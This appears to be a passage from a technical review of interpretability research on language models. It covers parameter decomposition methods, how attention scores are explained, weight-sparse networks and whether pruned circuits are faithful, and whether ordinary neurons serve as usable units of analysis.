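where each gate is 1 if the piece is active on the current token and 0 if it isn't. In a simple transcoder without bias terms, the gate is 1 exactly when vᵢ · x is positive. The gate times vᵢ · x is then the same as ReLU(vᵢ · x), so each latent amounts to a rank-one piece with a built-in rule for when to use it. This transcoder imitates a single matrix, while the ones described earlier imitate a whole MLP layer.

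Their own method, *activation-supported parameter decomposition* (ASPD), separates the gate for each piece of the weights from the direction that piece reads. It trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at the same time, and each latent switches one piece on or off. Both ASPD and their transcoder learn by matching the weight matrix's output directly. VPD learns by matching the model's final predictions, so in a deep model its training signal has to pass back through every later layer.

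They compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models, using an intruder test in which guessing scores 0.20.

| Method | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, ignoring importance below 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

With the cutoff its developers recommend, VPD does about as well as the transcoder on GPT-2 small. On the two larger models, its scores are close to chance. Training VPD to also match the matrix's output raised its scores somewhat, but they stayed well below ASPD's.

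This is discouraging for VPD, but VPD may be able to do better. Cao and colleagues ran it themselves and used the same coefficients for its loss terms on all three models, although Bushnaq and colleagues say these usually need adjusting. Cao and colleagues also decomposed a single matrix at a time, and removing parts of one matrix in a deep model may change the final predictions too little to provide much training signal.

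Neither ASPD nor the transcoder requires that the pieces sum to the weights or that they can be removed in any combination. Both could therefore allow a decomposition like the artificial one for the identity matrix. A gate that lets J/3 through only on (1,1,1) would give no error on the training data, and the decomposition wouldn't need −J/3 because its pieces don't have to sum to the weights. The formula can fairly be called parameter decomposition, but it lacks two of the conditions that were meant to ensure the pieces reflect the network.

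Cao and colleagues tried adding these conditions to their transcoder. On Qwen-3 8B, requiring the pieces to sum to the weights lowered its intruder score from 0.60 to 0.36, and training it to withstand random removal of pieces lowered the score to 0.22. They therefore left both conditions out, though they still think that being able to remove pieces in any combination could be valuable. But an intruder test only checks whether a piece is active on similar texts, and "all three inputs are present" is an easy label for J/3. Some of the transcoder's high score may come from learning tidy pieces that the network doesn't have.

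Editing the real weights is a better test of this. If J/3 is not a genuine part of the identity matrix, subtracting it should do damage elsewhere, and it does. The edited matrix maps (1,0,0) to (⅔, −⅓, −⅓). Cao and colleagues subtracted pieces from the original matrices and used a separately trained sparse autoencoder to see which features changed. When they targeted a single feature in Qwen-3 8B, the target's share of the total change was 6.7 times as large with ASPD's pieces as with randomly chosen ones. The ratio was 2.5 for the transcoder and slightly below 1 for VPD. ASPD's pieces therefore seem to correspond to something in the weights, but only about 5% of the change fell on the intended feature. The rest was spread over features that the edit was supposed to leave alone.

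## Computation in attention layers

The attribution graph for Haiku's answer "(B)" showed what some attention heads had copied, but not why they had attended to option B. Some researchers have tried to explain attention patterns by dividing the activations that enter a head into features, and others by dividing the head's weights into pieces.

### Where a head attends and what it copies

Let x be the residual stream vector at the current token and y the vector at an earlier token. Leaving out constants, a head uses its query matrix Q and its key matrix K to give this pair of tokens a score:

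score = Qx · Ky

The value matrix V and the output matrix O determine what the head copies. The head multiplies OVy by the proportion that softmax gives to y, then adds the result to the stream at the current token.

An MLP transcoder can't explain an attention score, because the score depends on two tokens and each transcoder latent depends on the residual stream at only one. In 2026, Draye and colleagues still held attention fixed in their graphs, and they call explaining it an important next step.

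Freezing attention sometimes leaves out what a researcher most wants to know. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output, but did not show why the heads attended to that word.

### Heads that do several things, and things that several heads do

Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, but a head can have several unrelated functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examined an early head in Haiku that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text. The head does attend from one line break to the previous one, but it also attends from the end of a long word to its beginning, and from "776" to "1" in 1776, which the model receives as two tokens.

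This head is polysemantic, but that doesn't imply superposition, because a head can write along many directions and later layers can use its output alone to distinguish its jobs. Polysemanticity would imply superposition for a neuron, which always writes along the same direction, so later layers need other neurons to determine which of its meanings applies.

The opposite problem is that several heads can share a single job. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for this in an 18-layer model using *multi-token transcoders*. Each latent in these transcoders moves information between tokens using its own fixed mixture of the layer's attention patterns. When the researchers restricted each latent to one head, they typically needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and the latents more often connected tokens that seemed unrelated. They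 took this as moderate evidence that heads share jobs, and they describe all their results as preliminary.

In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still suspected that attention heads share jobs, but wrote that they had "no confirmed example in a real LLM". They want an example that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only across several heads together.

### Scores as pairs of features

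Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a head's score using sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream. The SAE writes x as a sum of feature directions fᵢ with activations aᵢ, and y as a sum of directions fⱼ with activations bⱼ. Multiplying out the score gives one term for every pair:

score = sum over all pairs of aᵢ × bⱼ × (Qfᵢ · Kfⱼ), plus terms for constants and SAE errors

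In this invented example, a head at the word "is" scores the earlier word "It". At "is", a "linking verb" feature has an activation of 2 and a "present tense" feature has an activation of 1. At "It", a feature for the word "it" has an activation of 3 and a "start of sentence" feature has an activation of 1. The head's matrices give each feature at "is" a strength of ½ with the "it" feature and 0 with the "start of sentence" feature.

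| Feature at "is" | With "it" | With "start of sentence" |
|---|---|---|
| linking verb | 2 × 3 × ½ = 3 | 0 |
| present tense | 1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5 | 0 |

The score is 4.5, and two-thirds of it comes from the linking verb.

A researcher also needs to know which heads carried each edge of the graph. This is hard with transcoders because information can pass through a chain of heads. With ten heads per layer, three layers have 1,000 possible chains of three heads. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting SAE features between all the layers, so that each edge crosses only one layer, and then calculating each head's share of the edge. But this loses the transcoder's linear connections through MLP layers, so some edges may hold only for the prompt they traced.

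On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they found two steps:

1. At the first "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt". They add the information that this is the name of an aunt.
2. At the second "Aunt", other heads give high scores to tokens with features for names in general and for names of aunts and uncles. They therefore attend to "Sally" and copy it.

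To test the second step, the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the keys of a group of heads. Haiku then suggested generic names for an aunt instead of "Sally". They had to change 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, and they suspect other heads were compensating. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many changes.

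For the multiple-choice question, the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B, and responded more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. The researchers report that steering this feature at the different options supported this account. They could not find out how the model recognised 1945 as correct, because error terms hid the inputs from other tokens.

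Their most surprising result came from asking Haiku whether the colour of a banana is yellow. They expected the model to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but found no clear evidence that it did. Instead, one set of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't. When the researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in only the queries of these heads, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23. A graph with frozen attention could hardly have revealed this, because the features on "banana" were similar whether the colour in the question was yellow or red. The main difference was which heads carried them.

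Feature pairs can also explain attention that seems to make no sense from the words alone. Luger and colleagues found a head that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an "a" earlier in the text. The strongest pair was a feature for Ivory Coast and a feature for Zambia, which an earlier head had copied to "a" from the name of a Zambian charity. The head seemed to connect a country with something that didn't belong to it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

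These explanations do not break the heads into parts. For the head with three jobs, the pairs on a prompt about 1776 show only the job involving years. Even that job is hard to describe fully from individual prompts. The pairs always matched the token "1" with a three-digit ending, so the head appeared to cover every year from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested all of these years, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a limit that nothing in the pairs they had examined suggested.

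*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (October 2025) turns pairs of features into readable rules, such as a rule that a certain output feature becomes more likely when one feature appears before another.

### Scores as pairs of weight pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the query and key matrices instead, using VPD's rank-one subcomponents. They decompose each matrix for all the heads of a layer together. A piece reads the stream along one direction, v, but its output u has a separate part for each head, so one piece can affect several heads. For a single head, the score is

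score = sum over all pairs of (vᵢ · x) × (uᵢ · Ruⱼ) × (vⱼ · y)

where i runs over the query pieces and j over the key pieces. R is a rotation that depends on how far apart the two tokens are, which is how this model represents distance.

The invented example shows how this sum differs from the one over features. Ignoring distance, the same score could come from a query piece that reads along the sum of the "linking verb" and "present tense" directions, and a key piece that reads along "it". If the feature directions are at right angles and of length 1, the activations are 2 + 1 = 3 for the query piece and 3 for the key piece. With a strength of ½ between them, the score is again 3 × ½ × 3 = 4.5, but as a single term. The weights show that this head combines the two properties of the word "is" that the features show contributing separately.

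The rotation can make the same pair of pieces favour nearby tokens. Suppose uᵢ and uⱼ have length 1 and point the same way for the previous token, then turn 18 degrees apart with each further token. If the activations are 2 and 1.5, the pair adds 2 × 1.5 = 3 to the score of the previous token, 0 to the score of a token six places back, and −3 at eleven places back. Other things being equal, softmax then gives the previous token about 20 times as much attention as the token six places back. (Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds.)

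### Attention to the previous token

Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair like this in the second layer of their language model. One head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token on average, but several other heads also attend to that token a good deal. The layer has 15 live query pieces and 48 live key pieces. The largest query piece matters on 96.7% of tokens and the largest key piece on 99.8%. In several heads, these two pieces interact strongly and positively at short distances, and weakly or negatively at longer ones.

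When the researchers removed the query piece, average attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect. When they subtracted only this pair's contribution from the attention scores on individual prompts, attention to recent tokens disappeared.

Subtracting the pair is the more specific test, because the query piece also interacts with another key piece, which matters on 16% of tokens, mostly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This interaction is strongest at longer distances and directs attention to earlier boundaries in the text. Since the query piece is almost always active, the key piece determines when this happens. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes a similar distinction in feature-based work, separating the part of a head's score that favours certain tokens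 whatever the query from the part that depends on both tokens.

The experiments show that one piece of the weights controls attention to recent tokens in several heads. It is less certain that these heads carry out a single computation. If each head had separately learned to attend to recent tokens and happened to read along the same direction, their weights would still add up to one rank-one piece. VPD's frequency penalty would not separate them, because they matter on nearly all the same tokens. A commenter on *linkpost interpreting language model parameters*, the forum post that announced VPD, was also unsure whether the method could separate circuits that are active together.

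The result also doesn't clearly provide the example that Luger and colleagues want, since each head's preference for recent tokens is visible from that head alone. Bushnaq and colleagues compared the directions that the heads' value and output matrices read and write, and found about as much overlap as between random matrices. This weakly suggests that the heads collect different information from the same recent tokens.

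### "It is" and "there is"

Another query piece in the same layer is active on linking verbs such as "is", "was" and "seems". The researchers noticed that this piece usually matters after "it", "there" or "here", but not after "he" or "they", which the formula explains. In the invented example, if no key piece responds to "He", the last factor is 0 and the score is 3 × ½ × 0 = 0, so removing the query piece changes nothing, however active it is.

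Two key pieces interact strongly with this query piece, mainly in one head and more weakly in a second. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Together they help the model distinguish "there is a problem" and "it is unlikely" from "she is a doctor", which is useful because different kinds of text follow. Several value pieces tend to matter with both key pieces, while at least one matters only with the "there" piece.

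The pieces' roles are not cleanly separated. The "it" piece also matters when "it" refers to a real object, as in "It is mine", and the head sometimes connects a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence. In "make it probable", the "it" piece responds to "it" but the "there" piece does not. The evidence is weaker than for the previous token because it comes mainly from reading examples and comparing interaction strengths. Bushnaq and colleagues left the effect on later layers for future work.

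### How the two approaches compare

Both approaches give each pair a fixed strength, so in principle researchers could list every interaction without choosing a prompt. This is practical with VPD, where 15 query pieces and 48 key pieces make only 720 pairs. Luger and colleagues used a dictionary of 10 million features, which would give 100 trillion pairs for each head, so they look at the pairs active on one prompt. The difference is partly due to the models, since Haiku is a commercial model and the model used with VPD was built for research.

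Kamath and colleagues tested their explanation by changing features and observing the model's answers, which shows that the attention they explained affects behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues instead removed weights and measured the change in attention to the previous token, but did not report what the model then predicted. Their test has the advantage of altering the original weights, so it does not depend on whether an SAE has found the right features.

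VPD assumes that rank-one pieces suit attention. Jermyn and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tried to reproduce attention patterns from a modest number of rank-one query-key features, but they could not get a close match. About a thousand features for repeating earlier text accounted for nearly all of the match they did get, and adding more hardly helped. VPD's pieces and the small remainder Δ add up to the original matrices, so all the pairs together must give the right score, but it is not yet known whether a few pairs would be enough in a larger model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) looks for larger units, which are small groups of dimensions in which queries and keys have to align to produce a high score.

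Neither sum includes the softmax that follows it. A head could attend to a name if there is one and otherwise to a comma, because names score higher. The pairs for the comma would give the same score in both cases, so explaining the change in attention would require comparing that score with the scores of all the other tokens. Kamath and colleagues can make this comparison by hand, but have no automatic way to identify which competing tokens matter.

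Another option is to change the model so that there is less attention to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that made most of GPT-2's attention connections inactive. In one example, five heads accounted for 80% of the attribution, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. On average, accounting for 90% of the attribution took about a sixteenth as many token pairs as in the ordinary model. These explanations are shorter, but they describe the retrained model and may not hold for the original.

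## Networks trained to have sparse weights

Most decomposition methods try to separate the parts of an already trained network. Another option is to train a network whose parts are easier to separate. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in November 2025 by keeping almost all of a transformer's weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. The bracket-counting circuit comes from one of their models.

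This kind of sparsity differs from that of an SAE, in which few latents are active at once but each can connect to any number of others. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao says the big advantage of sparse weights is that there are no interference weights. He considers having to train a new model a downside, but the team accepts it because the circuits are so clean.

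### Training and pruning

Gao and colleagues trained their models, which resemble GPT-2, on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights by absolute value in every matrix and set the rest to zero. For example, if they kept two weights in a matrix containing 0.9, −0.4, 0.3 and 0.05, the result would be 0.9, −0.4, 0 and 0. The next step can still change all four, so a weight that was set to zero can return if it becomes one of the two largest. The models start out dense and become sparser over the first half of training. In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

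The limit on connections should discourage superposition. If a network spreads a concept over fifty coordinates of the residual stream, every neuron that uses the concept needs many connections to read it well. A neuron with only a few connections can read the concept better if the concept has its own coordinate.

To test whether this worked, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. One task is to continue a variable's name with ".add" if the variable is a set and "+=" if it is a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of at most 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

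They found these circuits by pruning. Every node (a neuron, an attention channel, or a single read from or write to the residual stream) gets a number. The method keeps the nodes whose number is positive and mean-ablates the rest. An optimiser adjusts these numbers to reduce both the task loss and the count of remaining nodes, while the network's weights stay fixed.

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth the size of the dense model's. Ablating only the circuit for a task severely damaged performance on that task.

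### Closing a string

In Python, a string that opens with a double quotation mark has to close with one, and the same goes for single marks. The published circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections:

1. The embeddings of the two opening marks write to different coordinates of the residual stream.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read these coordinates. One is a "quote detector", which is positive for both marks. The other is a "quote type classifier", which is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
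3. A head in a later attention layer uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query at the last token is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from there.
4. A positive value raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

For example, suppose the query is 8, and the key is 1 at the opening quotation mark and 0 at 20 other tokens. Softmax then gives the opening mark e⁸ / (e⁸ + 20), or about 99% of the attention. If the classifier is 1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head writes 0.99 or −0.99. The classifier could not also be the key, because a single mark would then score −8 and receive almost no attention.

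The researchers tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value on all training text. This did less than a fifth as much damage as setting it to zero.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this circuit uses nine of them. The other 32 presumably matter on other text, and the researchers found that only some of the circuit's nodes respond to a single thing across all the training data. But they are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit without first choosing a task. They are less hopeful about the circuit for a variable's type, whose channels have 100 connections, and the bracket circuit, whose channels have 283. The researchers chose these three circuits to study by hand because the circuits looked simple, and studying each one took about a day.

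### The cost of sparse weights

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as a dense model of similar ability, both to train and to run. Much of the gap comes from hardware, because graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Better software would help, but the researchers think models with this kind of sparsity can never be as efficient as dense ones.

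For a given total number of weights, making more of them zero shrinks the circuits but worsens the model's predictions. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrinks the circuits and improves the predictions. However, the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Gao and colleagues therefore do not expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. They hope to train a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, and to look for patterns in its circuits that also occur in stronger models. When they announced the work, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to larger circuits, such as those for a model's high-level goals, which would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede in the paper that circuits for complex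 behaviour would be extremely large even on optimistic assumptions, and that some behaviour may have no simple description.

The plan also depends on sparse and dense models working in similar ways. The same tokens tend to be hard for both, and the correlation is about as strong as between two dense models with different random seeds. This is weak evidence, because two models could do poorly on the same tokens for different reasons. The long nested lists that caused errors in the bracket circuit also caused errors in dense models, which is more encouraging.

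### Bridges to an existing model

Gao and colleagues have also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside a set of *bridges*, one before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that converts them back.

Training compares the converted activations with the real ones. It also uses mixed runs, which use the early layers of one model and the later layers of the other, with a bridge at the crossing. The aim is for a mixed run to make nearly the same predictions as the dense model. Ideally this would hold for every mixture of layers, but the researchers trained only on runs with one crossing.

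They tested the bridges on two behaviours of a dense model with four layers. In the first test, they gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the quote type classifier in the sparse model to its value for a single mark, then used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. In the second test, they changed a coordinate that distinguishes lines beginning with "while", which end in a colon, from lines beginning with "return". The probability of a colon rose, but less steeply.

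These results show that the bridge can translate a feature well enough to steer the dense model, but not that the dense model computes or uses the feature through the same circuit. The researchers call the work preliminary, and they chose both coordinates by hand. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists extra computation and possible loss of fidelity as two general drawbacks of training sparse models or auxiliary networks to explain a dense one.

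### Circuits that pruning may create

A more serious doubt is whether pruning finds circuits or makes them. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer sparse models on simple stories and largely reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two tasks, and two of the three sparse models did on a third. The circuits also looked interpretable. Drori then ran four experiments that suggest they may misrepresent the network:

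- *A nonsense task.* The model should normally continue "when rita went to the woods," with "she". Drori instead asked for a circuit that outputs "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task took about 10.
- *Missing attention.* In the original model, one head attends strongly to the name. In the pruned model, the same head attends equally to every token. It still works because the only value channels left are ones that respond to names.
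- *Changed roles.* One node in a pruned model separates questions from statements. In the original model, the same node's activation at the end of a sentence does not show whether the sentence is a question.
- *Different generalisation.* Drori pruned a model on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two people always had different genders. A circuit can get these right by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. When both people had the same gender, the original model was still right 81% of the time, so it cannot simply have been using the second rule. But of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss, many found only the second rule.

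Drori also cites earlier research in which networks with random weights performed well on vision tasks after similar masks were applied. Choosing which parts to keep is itself a way to fit data. A network with 20 removable nodes has about a million subsets of those nodes, and a search can select one whose contributions happen to add up to the desired answer. A low task loss after pruning is therefore weak evidence that the trained network contained the circuit.

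A reader replied that a screw's shape can indicate what it is for, even though someone who searches through enough randomly shaped pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw. Similarly, a circuit in a trained network may well be there for a reason, but the researcher needs some evidence of this besides the success of the search.

Drori's criticism applies to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising. Drori's experiments also differ from OpenAI's in ways that may matter. Drori set the removed nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages. Drori says that averages might have been more faithful, but that the circuits would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing a pronoun. One commenter had generally found that zeros gave larger circuits than averages.

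Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that their circuits do not fully pass causal scrubbing, and that replacing removed nodes with random values from the training data was much harder than using averages. They argued that the averages should do little harm because unusual activations ought to hurt performance more often than they help. That argument is weaker when an optimiser has searched for removals that help, as it did in Drori's nonsense task. The bracket circuit has better support because it correctly predicted a failure of the unpruned model.

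Another commenter, who works on parameter decomposition, had seen similar problems when pruning graphs made with that method. They suggested an adversarial search like VPD's, which would expose a circuit that depends on removing exactly the right nodes.

### Explaining single weights

Pruning starts from a chosen task, but a weight may serve several tasks. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether one short description could explain when a weight matters on any text like the model's training data. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of two sparse and two dense models.

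They set each weight to zero in turn and found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions of those tokens as short Python functions, such as "the token is 'import' or 'from'". To score a function, they removed the weight everywhere except where the function was true, then removed it only where the function was true.

Suppose removing a weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only on the described tokens reduces the increase to 0.0001, those tokens account for 90% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens reduces the increase to 0.0008, the other tokens account for 20%. The score is the lower of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A description passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of all tokens.

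| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia 70M, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is wider on the strictest test, which suggests that many of the dense models' weights passed the other tests by chance. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the strictest test. The abstract of a conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reports pass rates of 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, which match the results of the more lenient test on new text. The paper also concludes that most parameters in the sparse models have explanations, but this includes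 all the zero weights.

Some weights score poorly only because the descriptions are too limited. One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing mark while a string is still open. The best description scored −0.98 when descriptions could refer only to the current token, because you can't tell from a quotation mark alone whether it opens or closes a string. The best score rose to 0.83 when descriptions could refer to the previous eight tokens. The descriptions still can't express ideas such as "this phrase refers to a person".

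The weights can also show more than a neuron's activations do. One neuron in Drori's sparse model is most active on verbs such as "whispered" and "announced", so it could be labelled "speech verbs". Some of its input weights raise its activation on those verbs, but the label leaves out others that lower it on "thought" and "believed". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim stress that they have explained when a weight matters, but not what it computes.

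### A network with known parts

Sparse networks can also be used to test other methods, because researchers know more about what a correct decomposition of them would look like. Korznikov and colleagues built their small story model for this purpose, although its activations are sparse rather than its weights. Descriptions of its neurons predicted when the neurons were active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss.

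The SAE's vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 with the neurons' true ones. A transcoder with the same number of latents reached 0.709, and its reconstruction error was about a quarter of the SAE's. With four active latents instead of eight, the similarities were 0.378 for the SAE and 0.661 for the transcoder. The transcoder also did better with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

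This is some of the most direct evidence that transcoders recover a layer's parts better than SAEs do. However, the test favours transcoders, because a top-k transcoder can copy this layer exactly. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder still did better when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's. But its overall form was still much closer to this layer's than to an ordinary MLP layer's. The transcoder's score was also far from perfect, since a similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees.

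The researchers used the same model to watch polysemantic neurons form. They trained a dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer with 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, verbs after "they", the words "again" and "in", and expressions of time. The dense neurons' weights partly resembled weighted averages of the sparse neurons' weights, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15 for shuffled pairings. The superposition hypothesis predicts this pattern. Because the dense layer learned by copying a sparse one, the experiment can't show whether ordinary training produces polysemantic neurons for the same reason.

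## Whether ordinary neurons are good enough units

Two works from 2026 dispute the premise that a network's neurons are the wrong units for analyzing it. Both study ordinary models, without sparse training or an auxiliary network. If they are right, much of the work on decomposition may be unnecessary, at least for MLP layers, because the neurons are already usable units.

Neurons can be "usable" units in three senses. People may be able to say what each neuron responds to, a small number of neurons may be enough to produce a given behaviour, and those neurons may include everything the network uses for that behaviour. A network can have one of these properties without the others. For example, 200 neurons could reproduce a behaviour even though nobody can say what any of them responds to, and an interpretable neuron could be one of thousands needed to produce the behaviour.

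### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAEs used the wrong values. Earlier work usually treated the coordinates of an MLP layer's output as its neurons. They instead used the neurons' activations, which are more likely to be individually meaningful because the nonlinearity acts on each one separately. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of activations were about a hundredth the size of circuits made of output coordinates.

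The main tests were four tasks on subject-verb agreement. In one of them, the model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" instead of "has". Every sentence has a partner with the subject's number changed, and the score is the right verb form's logit lead over the wrong one. Arora and colleagues used 300 pairs per task to find a circuit and 40 others to test it:

1. For each neuron, they multiplied the difference in its value between the two sentences by the rate at which the lead changes with that value.
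2. They kept the neurons with the highest scores.
3. They replaced every other neuron's value with its average and measured how much of the lead remained in the original model.

The rate of change in step 1 can give a neuron's input too much credit. Llama's neurons use the function x × σ(x), where σ rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = 2, σ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. But the curve's slope is 1.09, so slope times input credits the input with 2.18, more than the whole output. The attribution rule RelP holds σ fixed at 0.88, which makes the credit exactly 1.76. RelP also holds attention and the rescaling of the stream fixed, as attribution graphs do. Where the network multiplies two numbers, RelP halves the credit for each so the two shares add up to the product.

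With RelP, about 200 of the model's more than 400,000 neurons preserved nearly all of the lead, and ablating only those neurons removed nearly all of it. Circuits of SAE latents needed about as many units to do equally well. With an older attribution method, neurons had done somewhat worse than SAE latents. Neurons also need no extra training, and they leave no error terms because their values are the layer's actual activations.

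This is good evidence that circuits of neurons can be small, but weaker evidence that they are complete. Arora and colleagues measure "completeness" by ablating the whole circuit, which other papers use as a test of necessity. This test would expose a backup that can do the whole job alone, but it would miss two contributions from outside the circuit, such as 2 and −2, that cancel on these sentences but not on others. It also does not show the effect of removing half the circuit. Because the score compares two forms of one verb, a circuit can score well without explaining why the model expects a verb at all.

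The connections are much less sparse than the neurons. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, the researchers needed about 100,000 connections to retain more than 80% of the lead. The string-closing circuit in OpenAI's sparse model has nine connections. Researchers can now get a short list of the neurons that matter for agreement, but a diagram of how those neurons work together would still be far too large to read.

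Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B and found 257 high-scoring neurons. They picked 23 of these with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, much like those Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the values of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capitals of other states. Across 50 questions of this kind, adjusting a single neuron in the "say a capital" group could make the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most cases.

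A different model and a different kind of unit gave nearly the same groups, which is striking, but the researchers knew which groups to look for, and their account leaves out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some labels also poorly describe what the neurons do in this circuit. The description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group is mainly about Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group supposedly responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that the field needs better ways to group and describe them.

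### The cat-and-car neuron again

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata made a bolder claim about readability in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, helped write *Zoom In*, which used the neuron for cats and cars as an example of polysemanticity. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons that look polysemantic first learned one concept and then extended to related ones, a process he calls *recursive generalization*. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A researcher who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

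When two concepts share a neuron because of superposition, the pairing is almost arbitrary and studying it reveals little, but if one concept grew out of the other, a researcher may be able to find the link. In an extract in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Cammarata describes a neuron in a frontier model that responded to "pr", to web addresses containing encoded text, and to some Bengali. He thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses and found "pr" words.

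The older case that such neurons detect an arbitrary mixture of things rested on a reasonable test. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, a neuron that detected some property common to cats and cars, such as sleekness, should also respond to snakes and ferrets. Researchers generated images that strongly activated such neurons and found only cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape, and this explanation passes a similar test. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* adds that V-shaped flames activate it while rounded shapes reduce its activation. However, *Zoom In* described the neuron as detecting whiskers and eyes on cats and shiny bodywork on cars, which a V shape does not obviously explain.

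Cammarata also reexamines the circuit that gave superposition its name, in which a car detector passes its signal to several neurons that mostly detect dogs. If the network were storing "car" across those neurons, some later neuron should read it back out, but he says none does.

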